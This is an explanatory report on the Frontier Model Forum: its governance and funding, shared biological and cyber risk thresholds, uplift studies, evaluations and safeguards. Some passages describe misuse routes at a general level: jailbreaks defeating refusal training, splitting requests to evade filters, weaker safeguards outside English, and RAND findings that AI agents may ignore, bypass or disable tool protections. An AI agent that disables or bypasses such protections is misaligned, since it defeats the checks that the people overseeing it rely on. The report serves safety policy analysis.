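# The Frontier Model Forum's work on biological and cyber risks from AI

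## What the Forum is and how its working groups operate

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit organisation through which six AI developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) coordinate on the most severe risks from their most advanced models. It deals mainly with the risk that someone could use a model to help make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, or to carry out a cyber attack on systems that many people depend on, such as water or energy supplies. The Forum publishes shared definitions and guidance on these risks, pays for outside research, and runs a channel through which its members exchange sensitive findings. It is not a regulator, and its guidance is voluntary.

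"Frontier" refers to the state of the art, which keeps changing. For membership, the Forum counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on either ordinary performance benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, this definition is deliberately wider than the current state of the art so that more organisations can contribute.

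### Founding, mandates and membership

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum on 26 July 2023. Their joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, listed four aims: safety research, best practices, sharing knowledge with governments and others, and support for applications that address problems like climate change and cancer. The last is not among the Forum's three current mandates, which are to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to facilitate information sharing among government, academia, civil society and industry.

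Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. The Frontier Model Forum required both to show that they were deploying frontier models or actively building toward them, and that they had a record of building safety measures into development. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets out the three criteria in more detail:

- **Frontier capability.** A firm must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
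- **A track record of safety.** A firm must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must have review processes that can delay or suspend a model's deployment, and it must support safety research, including evaluations by third parties.
- **Intention to contribute.** A firm must take part in the Forum's workshops and activities and support its safety work financially for at least three years.

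These criteria test whether a firm has safety processes but do not set a safety standard that its models must meet. All six members are American companies, so agreement within the Forum does not mean the whole industry agrees.

### Governance and money

Chris Meserole has led the Forum since October 2023. He previously directed the AI and emerging technology initiative at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. An operating board of member representatives oversees the Forum's work. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six board members, one from each firm, most of whom have titles in policy, public affairs or governance. They include Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy.

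The founders also promised an advisory board with a range of outside perspectives. An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* still described the board as planned, but the Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the executive director and the operating board. Outsiders contribute to the Forum's documents but have no formal role in overseeing the organization.

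Members' fees fund the Forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Programmes made up 55% of spending in 2024 and 61% in 2025, and most of the rest went to administration. With a budget of this size, the Forum relies heavily on experts who work for its members.

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues and trade associations. Such organisations may lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it. In *The AI Security Landscape*, written testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) promised not to advocate specific policy measures. The line between informing and advocating is not always clear. Meserole also recommended in the testimony that policymakers strengthen existing information-sharing channels instead of creating new ones, and the Forum regularly responds to government consultations on AI.

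The Forum's membership and leadership have been stable. In June 2026, Meserole was still executive director and named the same six members. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, which lists its documents and announcements through July 2026, contains no notice of a member joining or leaving since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, or of a new director since Meserole's appointment in October 2023. The Forum's latest reported revenue is for the 2025 financial year.

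Three Forum members are now planning a second organisation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with the other two companies on the project. People familiar with the plan told The Information, for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and is modelled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The first two overlap with subjects on which the Forum already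 writes guidance.

### How the working groups produce a document

The Forum organises its work into standing programmes called workstreams. The annual report describes four: AI-Bio, AI-Cyber, AI Security (protecting models from theft and tampering) and Frontier AI Frameworks. By June 2026 the Forum also listed an AI-Nuclear workstream on its website.

The AI-Bio group holds bi-monthly meetings where biosafety experts from inside and outside the member firms discuss how an attack might unfold, how to test models, where to set thresholds and which safeguards to use. The outside participants come from fields such as virology, bioengineering and pandemic preparedness, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream*. The Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* describes similar collaboration with specialists in network security, cryptography and incident response. Government participants also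 joined the discussions for at least one document, a 2025 brief on biosafety thresholds.

The resulting text records what the participants can agree on. Where members' policies differ, the documents usually state what the policies have in common, describe the variations and label the rest an open question. They are therefore a good guide to where the firms' policies overlap, but a point that one firm does not accept is unlikely to appear as a recommendation.

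Before publication, experts review the draft for information hazards, which are risks that publishing true information will help someone do harm. For example, a detailed account of which biological tasks a model performs well could help both a safety researcher and an attacker. The AI-Bio group also considers "attention hazards", where a publication draws malicious actors' interest to a possibility they might otherwise have overlooked. A drawback of this review is that outsiders cannot check evidence the Forum withholds.

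The Forum publishes most of its finished documents as issue briefs, which are short papers on a single question, or as technical reports, which treat a subject at greater length. Between October 2023 and July 2026 it published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports.

Most of this guidance describes what firms do more than it tells them what to do. For instance, the Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) presents itself as a survey of common practice. Some documents are more prescriptive. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* states what developers "should" include in their policies, but it calls these statements a preliminary consensus and says other approaches may work.

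### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum also supports research outside its member firms, mainly through the AI Safety Fund. The four founding members set up the fund in October 2023 with four philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. They started it with just over $10 million, and the annual report now puts it at $12 million. The fund's main purpose was to develop better ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*.

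The fund has made two rounds of grants. The first gave $4 million to 12 recipients. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients chosen from over 100 proposals. The grants cover biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence).

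At first the Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, administered the fund with help from an advisory committee that included independent experts. In June 2025 Meridian announced it was closing, and the Forum took over management. The developers had always supplied part of the money, but an organisation they fund and oversee now also manages grants to researchers who study their models' risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says the remaining money will go to narrowly scoped projects on urgent research bottlenecks.

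### Frontier AI frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Much of the Forum's guidance concerns frontier AI frameworks, which are published policies that state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. The first appeared in late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework.

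The idea spread after the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting in South Korea in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including all six current Forum members, agreed there to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Benjamin reported in *Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI agree on AI safety commitments*. Each company that had not yet published a framework promised to do so. The commitments also call on companies to define risk thresholds with input from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate. By June 2025 every Forum member had a framework.

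The Forum's brief on components divides a framework into five parts: identifying risks, setting thresholds, assessing whether a model has reached them, reducing the risk, and governing the process inside the company. Together, the parts form an "if-then" rule. If a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer must assess it more closely and may need stronger safeguards. If the safeguards are not good enough, the developer commits to "appropriate action", such as restricting further development or public deployment. The developer writes the rule before commercial pressure to release a particular model arises, but it also usually decides for itself whether the model has met the conditions.

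Frameworks cover only some of the risks from AI. The Forum considers them most useful where a model adds to the danger from existing tools, where the harm could be very large, where there is a credible path to that harm, and where the damage could be sudden or irreversible. As of June 2025, every member's framework covered at least two of three areas: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats, and models that act autonomously in dangerous ways.

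### Dual use and uplift

These policies are hard to write for two reasons. The first is that many of the capabilities in question are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The biological knowledge that helps a model speed up drug discovery could also help someone make a weapon. An agent that finds unknown software flaws is useful both to people who repair them and to people who exploit them. Removing these capabilities would therefore also remove their benefits.

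The second is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other available resources, such as a search engine. A model that only repeats textbook information may provide little uplift, even if the subject sounds alarming.

Measuring uplift requires a baseline, and the members have not settled on one. A developer can compare its model with the resources available in a fixed year, which gives a stable benchmark but may penalise a cautious developer if competitors move ahead with weaker safeguards. It can instead compare its model with whatever is available today, including rival models, but this allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose ten models come out in succession, each only slightly more helpful to an attacker than the last. None adds enough to cause concern by itself, yet the tenth may be far more dangerous than anything that existed before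 the first.

In mid-2025, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Meta asked whether a model made possible "net new" outcomes that existing tools did not. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI said they might reconsider their safeguards if a competitor went ahead without comparable ones, though Anthropic and OpenAI said they would remain more protective than that competitor. These clauses show the limits of a voluntary system, since one firm's restraint depends partly on what the others do.

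### Four kinds of threshold

A framework also needs thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief from February 2025, compares four approaches to setting them.

**Compute thresholds** are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. This is relatively easy to measure, and models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable. But better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computation, and a large model may be harmless. In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* treated compute as a useful stand-in until better measures matured. The later brief recommends it at most as a first filter. Lawmakers still use compute thresholds. According to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining frontier model*, the EU sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and California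 and New York set theirs at 10^26.

**Risk thresholds** set a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as a maximum probability of an event that kills a given number of people. They most directly address what society cares about. Aviation regulators can set such limits because they have long records of failures. AI developers have no comparable data on catastrophic misuse, so any precise figure would rest largely on expert judgement.

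A **capability threshold** is an ability that would make a model unacceptably risky without safeguards, such as giving clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers can test for such an ability more easily than they can estimate the probability of an attack. However, testing the model alone may not show how people will use it after release or what other obstacles an attacker would face.

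**Outcome-based thresholds** start from a harm that must not happen and work backwards through scenarios in which a model could help cause it. Meta's framework uses them. This approach ties testing to real-world consequences, but the Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* notes that comprehensive and realistic scenarios are hard to write and evaluate.

Capability thresholds have become the most common choice because capability tracks danger more closely than compute does and is easier for developers to measure than risk. Capability is still not a measure of risk itself. When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer has reason to investigate further and perhaps add safeguards. The Forum's brief leaves open how much evidence should be required to conclude that a model has crossed one.

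## Biology: shared thresholds, tests and safeguards

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum include a threshold for biological risk in their frontier AI frameworks. When the Forum compared these thresholds in May 2025, it found that they varied slightly but shared one idea: a model needs closer attention if it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them. The Forum calls this the "non-expert uplift" threshold.

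An attack may still be unlikely even if a model crosses the threshold, because the attacker would also need laboratory space and dangerous materials.

### How the firms' wordings differ

The table below compares the firms' wordings as of May 2025. Where a firm has several tiers, the table shows the one closest to the shared threshold.

| Firm | Who receives the help | Baseline for comparison | What the help must make possible |
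|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject expert | Other publicly available research or tools | Reliably producing and deploying a CBRN weapon |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or technical background | Online resources of 2023 | Obtaining, producing or deploying a CBRN weapon |
| Google | An actor with few resources | None stated | A substantially greater ability to cause mass casualties |
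| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Existing tools and resources | Consistently carrying out complex laboratory protocols |
| Microsoft | A low-skilled actor | None stated | Developing and delivering a known CBRN threat |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |

Some of these differences could change whether a model is judged to cross a threshold. Amazon's wording requires help with both production and deployment, while Anthropic's requires help with only one stage. A model useful only for production could cross Anthropic's threshold but not Amazon's. Amazon and Meta also consider whether people could succeed reliably or consistently, which is not in the other four wordings.

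Several firms have further thresholds for models that help trained experts or state programmes, but the Forum found full agreement only on low-skilled actors. Firms also revise their frameworks, so the table may not match their current commitments. Google, for instance, published a new version in September 2025.

None of the wordings defines how much help is "significant" (some firms write "meaningful" or "material"). Whether a model's help counts as significant depends on how that word is defined and on the baseline. Suppose 10% of novices complete a dangerous task with a model, 6% do so with today's internet, and 2% could have done so with the resources of 2021. Compared with today's internet, the model raises the success rate by four percentage points, to about 1.7 times the baseline. Compared with 2021, it raises the rate by eight points, to five times the baseline.

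If a firm defines "significant" as at least a doubling, the model crosses the threshold on the 2021 baseline but not on today's. If the firm requires a rise of ten percentage points, the model crosses on neither baseline, and if it requires three points, the model crosses on both. A firm that demands reliable success might also decide that a 10% success rate is too low on any baseline. The Forum acknowledges that this subjectivity makes it harder to compare firms' safety decisions, and has suggested that members agree on a definition.

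### Tests and evidence

To apply the threshold, a developer needs evidence of what its model can do. In December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum sorted biological tests into three methods:

- **Benchmarks** are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Developers can repeat them easily and compare results across models.
- **Red-team exercises** have people, often experts, interact with a model and try to get harmful help from it.
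- **Controlled studies** compare people who have access to a model with people who have only other resources, such as internet search. Of the three methods, this one measures uplift most directly.

The Forum also divided the tests into four domains: general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and automated processes. Tests of hazardous knowledge cover the stages of an attack, from the first idea to the release of an agent. Tests of automated processes measure whether a model can carry out such steps itself, rather than only explain them. Developers often run capability tests before adding safeguards, then run separate evaluations to see whether harmful information still gets through the safeguards.

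A single test is unlikely to show clearly that a model has crossed the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers base the decision on several evaluations and kinds of evidence, including checks on known bottlenecks, which are the difficult stages where an attacker might fail. These checks measure whether a model does significantly better than the baseline at five things: generating and assessing ideas, helping to acquire materials and equipment, helping with design and troubleshooting, helping with release, and conducting biological research autonomously. Because there is no agreed standard for how much evidence is enough, two firms could follow the same advice, see the same results and reach different conclusions.

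Through the AI Safety Fund, the Forum also supported the creation of the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the test contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology research, many of which require the model to interpret photographs or microscope images. These questions are closer to laboratory work than textbook questions, but a correct answer from a model does not show that a novice could act on the answer.

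### The laboratory trial

The Forum co-funded a randomised trial of whether models help novices in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' separate filters for dangerous content were off.

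Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without human guidance on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four people in the model group (5.2%) succeeded, as did five in the internet group (6.6%).

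| Outcome | Difference in success rate, model group minus internet group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 percentage points | −9.9 to 6.9 |
| Measuring liquids | +4.2 | −8.6 to 16.9 |
| Cell culture | +13.6 | −1.8 to 28.1 |
| DNA assembly | −2.8 | −14.9 to 9.2 |
| Virus production | +6.3 | −5.2 to 17.8 |
| Measuring RNA | +3.8 | −5.6 to 13.4 |

Every interval includes zero, so none of these differences is statistically significant. The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger (79.7% compared with 62.5%) and statistically significant. People with models also got further through the tasks even when they did not finish, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

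The trial is weak evidence that models provide no uplift, because so few people finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range is compatible with a small disadvantage or a substantial benefit, but makes a very large effect unlikely for the models and people in the trial.

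The trial also left out important parts of a real attack. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and its materials, and separated the tasks so participants never had to connect them into one process. Hong and colleagues caution against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

The Forum and its members were involved in the study. Meserole sat on the advisory board that reviewed the risks of publication and authorised publication, and employees of all six firms helped with design or operations. But the funders had no authority over the design, the researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the people who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. These precautions make it harder for a funder to influence the findings.

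### Why a computer-based study found more uplift

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on biology tasks done on computers. In the study, 57 novices worked on problems from eight sets of tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. The study's headline figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer, not the accuracy.

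On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7% on average, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts without them. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison does not show that the novices had become as capable as virologists. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, which suggests that many participants did not use the models as effectively as they could have.

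The uplift also varied by task. On a long virology design problem, novices with models scored slightly lower than those without (53.4% against 58.2%). Both groups had received the key research paper, so a model's help in finding information may have been less useful. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is hard to interpret.

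The two studies could differ because a person can copy a correct answer from a model, but growing cells also requires careful technique and the ability to tell whether the cells are healthy. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a demonstration conveys these skills better than text. Another possible reason is that the trial's main outcome required success at three difficult tasks, so a participant who failed one did not meet it, regardless of progress on the others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

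A lack of hands-on skill does not explain all of the failures. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, a policy research organisation, to re-examine the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They focused on DNA assembly, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set before starting the physical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the correct materials, and 12 of them succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and later used the wrong ones.

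By the new count, only 29 people used both the right pieces and a workable method in their final attempt. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate in the physical step was as high as 41%, roughly double what the original count implied. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models had often given bad advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. Newer models might provide more uplift, but checking their advice against old transcripts doesn't show how well novices would do with them in a laboratory.

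Both studies used models from 2025, so neither measures how much current models help. Developers are still working out how to test laboratory skills. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data, partly because tests that use polished figures from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

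### Safeguards inside and outside the model

If the evidence suggests that a model has reached the threshold, the developer has to decide how to prevent misuse. In July 2025, the Frontier Model Forum grouped safeguards by five functions and three levels: the model, the system around it, and wider society.

*Capability limitation* aims to keep dangerous knowledge or skills out of the model. A developer might filter detailed information about weapons from the training data. But some of the same knowledge is useful for vaccine research, and a model may still use harmless material to infer what was removed. *Behavioural alignment* leaves the capability in place and shapes how the model responds, for example by training it to refuse requests about bioweapons. Jailbreaks can get around this training, and someone who can retrain the model may be able to undo it.

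At the system level, *detection and intervention* includes automated filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. Users may evade these filters by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts or spreading it across accounts. Strict filters can also block legitimate scientists. *Access control* limits who can use a model or its riskier capabilities, for instance by verifying users' identities. Impostors can use stolen identities, and the checks raise privacy concerns for other users.

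The fifth function, *supporting ecosystem mitigations*, works at the level of society. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, and AI developers can help by sharing information about new forms of misuse. Screening may miss sequences that are not in a company's database, and some companies do not screen.

The Forum gives three reasons why developers need these outside defences as well as their own. First, layers of protection are more useful when they fail for different reasons, so that one weakness does not defeat them all. Second, capable models become cheaper to build over time, so another developer may eventually release one with similar abilities and no safeguards. Third, protections inside a model vary in strength and may be especially fragile in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

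Zhang and colleagues' study offers some evidence that model safeguards were weak in 2025. Nearly 90% of the participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. That figure comes from an analysis of what participants wrote, and the tasks were test questions rather than plans for an attack, so it does not show that 90% defeated a safeguard. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but misleading answers might deter misuse better than refusals, because a determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. The Forum lists deliberately wrong answers as an experimental technique but warns that they could mislead legitimate researchers.

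The Forum found that refusal training and automated monitoring were the most common safeguards among developers. It did not rank the techniques or recommend a combination, because researchers were still studying how well each one withstands attack. It advised developers to choose safeguards for specific, plausible threats and then test whether they work.

### When agents use biological tools

Most of this guidance assumes that a person is asking a general-purpose model for help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, an issue brief from July 2026, considers what happens when an AI agent can also operate biological tools, which are specialised AI models trained on biological data, for example to predict or design proteins. The Forum distinguishes two risks.

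The first is wider access. Many biological tools are difficult to use because a person has to choose the right one, prepare the data, write code and interpret technical results. An agent could do much of this for someone without the training, even if it added nothing to biological science. The Forum cites a June 2026 RAND assessment in which agents could already perform initial tasks in selecting and operating such tools. Leading agents also matched or exceeded human experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that combines biology with software work, and one OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot that assembled DNA.

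The second risk is more severe harm. An AI agent might help a skilled group search through many possible designs, improve a biological agent's properties or combine several tools in ways that would be impractical by hand. This risk largely falls outside the threshold that all six firms share, which concerns people with limited expertise. Some firms' higher tiers cover it, but the firms agree less about those tiers.

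Testing each system alone can miss both risks. A biological tool may appear hard to misuse because it requires an expert operator, while a general-purpose model may appear limited because it cannot do specialised design work. When the two are combined, the model acts as an agent that operates the tool, and the tool does the design work. An agent might also use published papers and open-source software to recreate a tool whose makers had restricted it, and testing the original tool would not reveal this.

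The same problem affects safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum cites RAND experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable protections built into individual tools. It therefore recommends that developers test agents and tools together, and add access limits, activity logs and human review for higher-risk work. Monitoring also has to cover more than conversations, since the warning signs may be spread across an agent's code, its use of data and its calls to different tools.

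## Cyber: shared thresholds, tests and safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) came out on 13 February and was the Forum's first technical report on a single area of risk. It draws on discussions among experts at the six member firms, all of which list advanced cyber threats as a key risk in their frontier AI frameworks.

The report covers thresholds, tests and safeguards, as the biology guidance does, but cyber risk is harder to define. Attackers find new software flaws while defenders patch old ones, so an ability that is alarming today may be routine in defence in a few years.

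### Threat modelling

Threat modelling means working out who might attack, how they would do it and where a model would help them. Developers start with the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. They study past attacks such as NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, and consult security experts. They then write scenarios that specify the attacker, the weakness they exploit, the stages of the attack and the likely damage.

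The stages form a "kill chain", the sequence of steps an attacker must complete. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, divides an attack into seven steps in its report *The Offensive Frontier* (2026): scanning the target, getting in, establishing a foothold, obtaining credentials, gaining higher privileges, moving to other systems and achieving the objective.

Some steps hold attackers back more than others. Many people can gather public information about a company, but few can find a zero-day, which is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to look for these bottlenecks and test whether a model removes them. It lists five abilities to compare with a baseline:

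- planning an attack
- discovering a new zero-day
- developing complex malware
- gaining privileges or moving within a system
- attacking a well-protected target without human help

As in biology, developers should weigh several kinds of evidence together. They should also update their threat models as they learn how attackers are using AI.

### The two shared thresholds

The firms' frameworks mostly use variations of two thresholds. A model crosses the "non-expert uplift" threshold if it significantly helps people with limited cybersecurity expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. It crosses the "autonomous cyberattack" threshold if it can carry out an attack from start to finish without human intervention. Autonomy matters because an autonomous system could attack many targets around the clock, while a human attacker can work on only a few at a time.

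The table compares the firms' wordings as of February 2026. For Microsoft and OpenAI, it shows the tier each firm calls "High".

| Firm | Attacker's skill | Zero-days and other new flaws | Well-protected targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderate, such as an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations | Discovering new, high-value flaws and automating their exploitation | Not mentioned |
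| Anthropic | Not stated | Discovering new zero-day exploit chains, as one example of a sophisticated attack | Not mentioned |
| Google | Not stated | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Meta | Not stated | Finding and reliably exploiting critical zero-days before defenders can patch them | Automated break-in to a corporate network that follows best security practice |
| Microsoft | Low to medium | Discovering new zero-day exploit chains, as one example of a disruptive attack | Not mentioned in this tier |
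| OpenAI | Not stated | Automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws | Automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets |

The firms' cyber thresholds have less in common than their biology thresholds, which all describe the person receiving help. For cyber, only Amazon and Microsoft specify a skill level. Google's threshold is met when a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", which leaves most of the decision to judgement. Meta has a separate threshold for widespread economic damage from fraud and scams, which need not involve breaking into a computer.

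These differences would matter for a model that can find and exploit new flaws by itself but cannot complete a whole attack. It could cross OpenAI's threshold, which requires only one of the two abilities in the table. To cross Meta's zero-day threshold, it would have to reliably exploit critical flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders could patch them. Whether it crossed Amazon's would depend on how much it helps a moderately skilled person compared with other public tools.

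The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges several gaps, including that the thresholds generally do not address highly skilled, well-resourced attackers. These attackers may be able to do the most harm, but they may gain less from a model because they already have the skills. Microsoft is an exception because its top tier covers models that help expert attackers against hardened targets.

The thresholds also do not settle how to count small amounts of help to many people. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of a successful attack from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Over 50,000 attempts, that small increase would mean about 50 more successful attacks.

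The firms also haven't agreed on what counts as "significant" help. In cyber, a threshold that refers to "hardened" or "best-practice" targets also depends on a security standard, and the Forum found limited consensus on what that standard should be.

### What the tests measure and miss

**Capture-the-flag exercises** give an AI agent a security challenge, such as breaking into a virtual machine, in an isolated environment. They test practical skill and have a clear measure of success. But the agent has an explicit goal, while a real attacker faces more ambiguity. Solutions to some public challenges are online, so a model may have seen them in training. Developers also give their agents different tools and prompts, which makes results hard to compare across firms.

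**Cyber ranges** simulate a whole network, so the agent has to combine several steps and adapt as it goes. They are more realistic, but may have no defenders looking for intruders. An agent that succeeds in a range might therefore fail on a monitored network.

**Benchmarks** are easy to repeat, as in biology, but a model may score highly because the answers were in its training data. Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning models score so highly that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

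**Controlled trials** are again the most direct test of non-expert uplift, but they are rare. The Frontier Model Forum lists more than 40 public documents on cyber evaluations, though it doesn't claim the list is complete. It records an uplift study in only two of them, both from 2024. Most of this evidence therefore concerns what models can do by themselves, and developers can learn little from it about how much models help novices.

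The firms also use different tests. Seven of the nine benchmarks in the Forum's comparison were cited by only one firm. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta all cited Cybench, which measures whether an agent can identify and exploit vulnerabilities. In April 2026, less than two months after the Forum's report, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete every Cybench task, according to Meserole. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also solved a complex cyber range built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. A perfect score shows that a model can do everything in the test, but not how much more it can do.

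Most of these tests are in English. The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 issue brief, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, warns that English-only tests can miss weaknesses in safeguards and underestimate what a model can do with technical knowledge in other languages. It cites a joint test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. In that test, protection against jailbreaks was consistently the weakest safeguard, especially outside English. The test covered five categories of harm, so it is only indirect evidence about advanced cyber attacks.

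The Forum recommends that native speakers and technical experts design the tests together, because translating an English test is not enough. It also recommends that developers measure uplift against what a person could find by searching in the same language. Since no firm can test thousands of languages in depth, the Forum suggests full coverage for high-priority languages and a minimum safety standard for those with little data.

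### Were the new capabilities on trend?

Meserole told the House subcommittee in June 2026 that the latest models' cyber capabilities should not have surprised anyone. His main example was SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. In early 2025, researchers forecast that the best score would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. Leading models scored around 80% at the beginning of 2026, and Mythos later scored 93%.

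Meserole also pointed to real software flaws that AI had found. In 2024, an AI system found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, during a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In 2025, a team at the University of California, Berkeley used AI to find 15 zero-days, and Google's Big Sleep agent later found about 20.

These figures show steady progress, but they are weak evidence that the cyber capabilities of 2026 were predictable. The forecast was about software engineering, not attacks. Large improvements can also look small when percentages are near 100. A rise from 80% to 93%, for example, cuts the share of failed tasks by about two-thirds, from 20% to 7%. The zero-day counts come from separate projects that searched different software, and Meserole gave no comparable count for 2026 models.

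Direct measurements of cyber skill provide better support. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In May 2026, the institute reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete autonomously was doubling every few months, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

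Other observers describe a more abrupt change. Booz Allen Hamilton, which has a commercial interest in demand for cyber defence, found that a leading model could carry out every stage of an attack against a real network, and called this a "critical threshold". The finding does not necessarily contradict Meserole's argument.

Suppose an attack has seven steps and a model has an independent 80% chance of completing each one. The model would complete the whole attack about 21% of the time. At 95% per step, it would do so about 70% of the time. Gradual improvement in individual skills can therefore make a model much more likely to complete an attack from start to finish. A developer could forecast benchmark scores correctly and still misjudge when a model will cross the autonomous threshold.

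### Safeguards and vetted access

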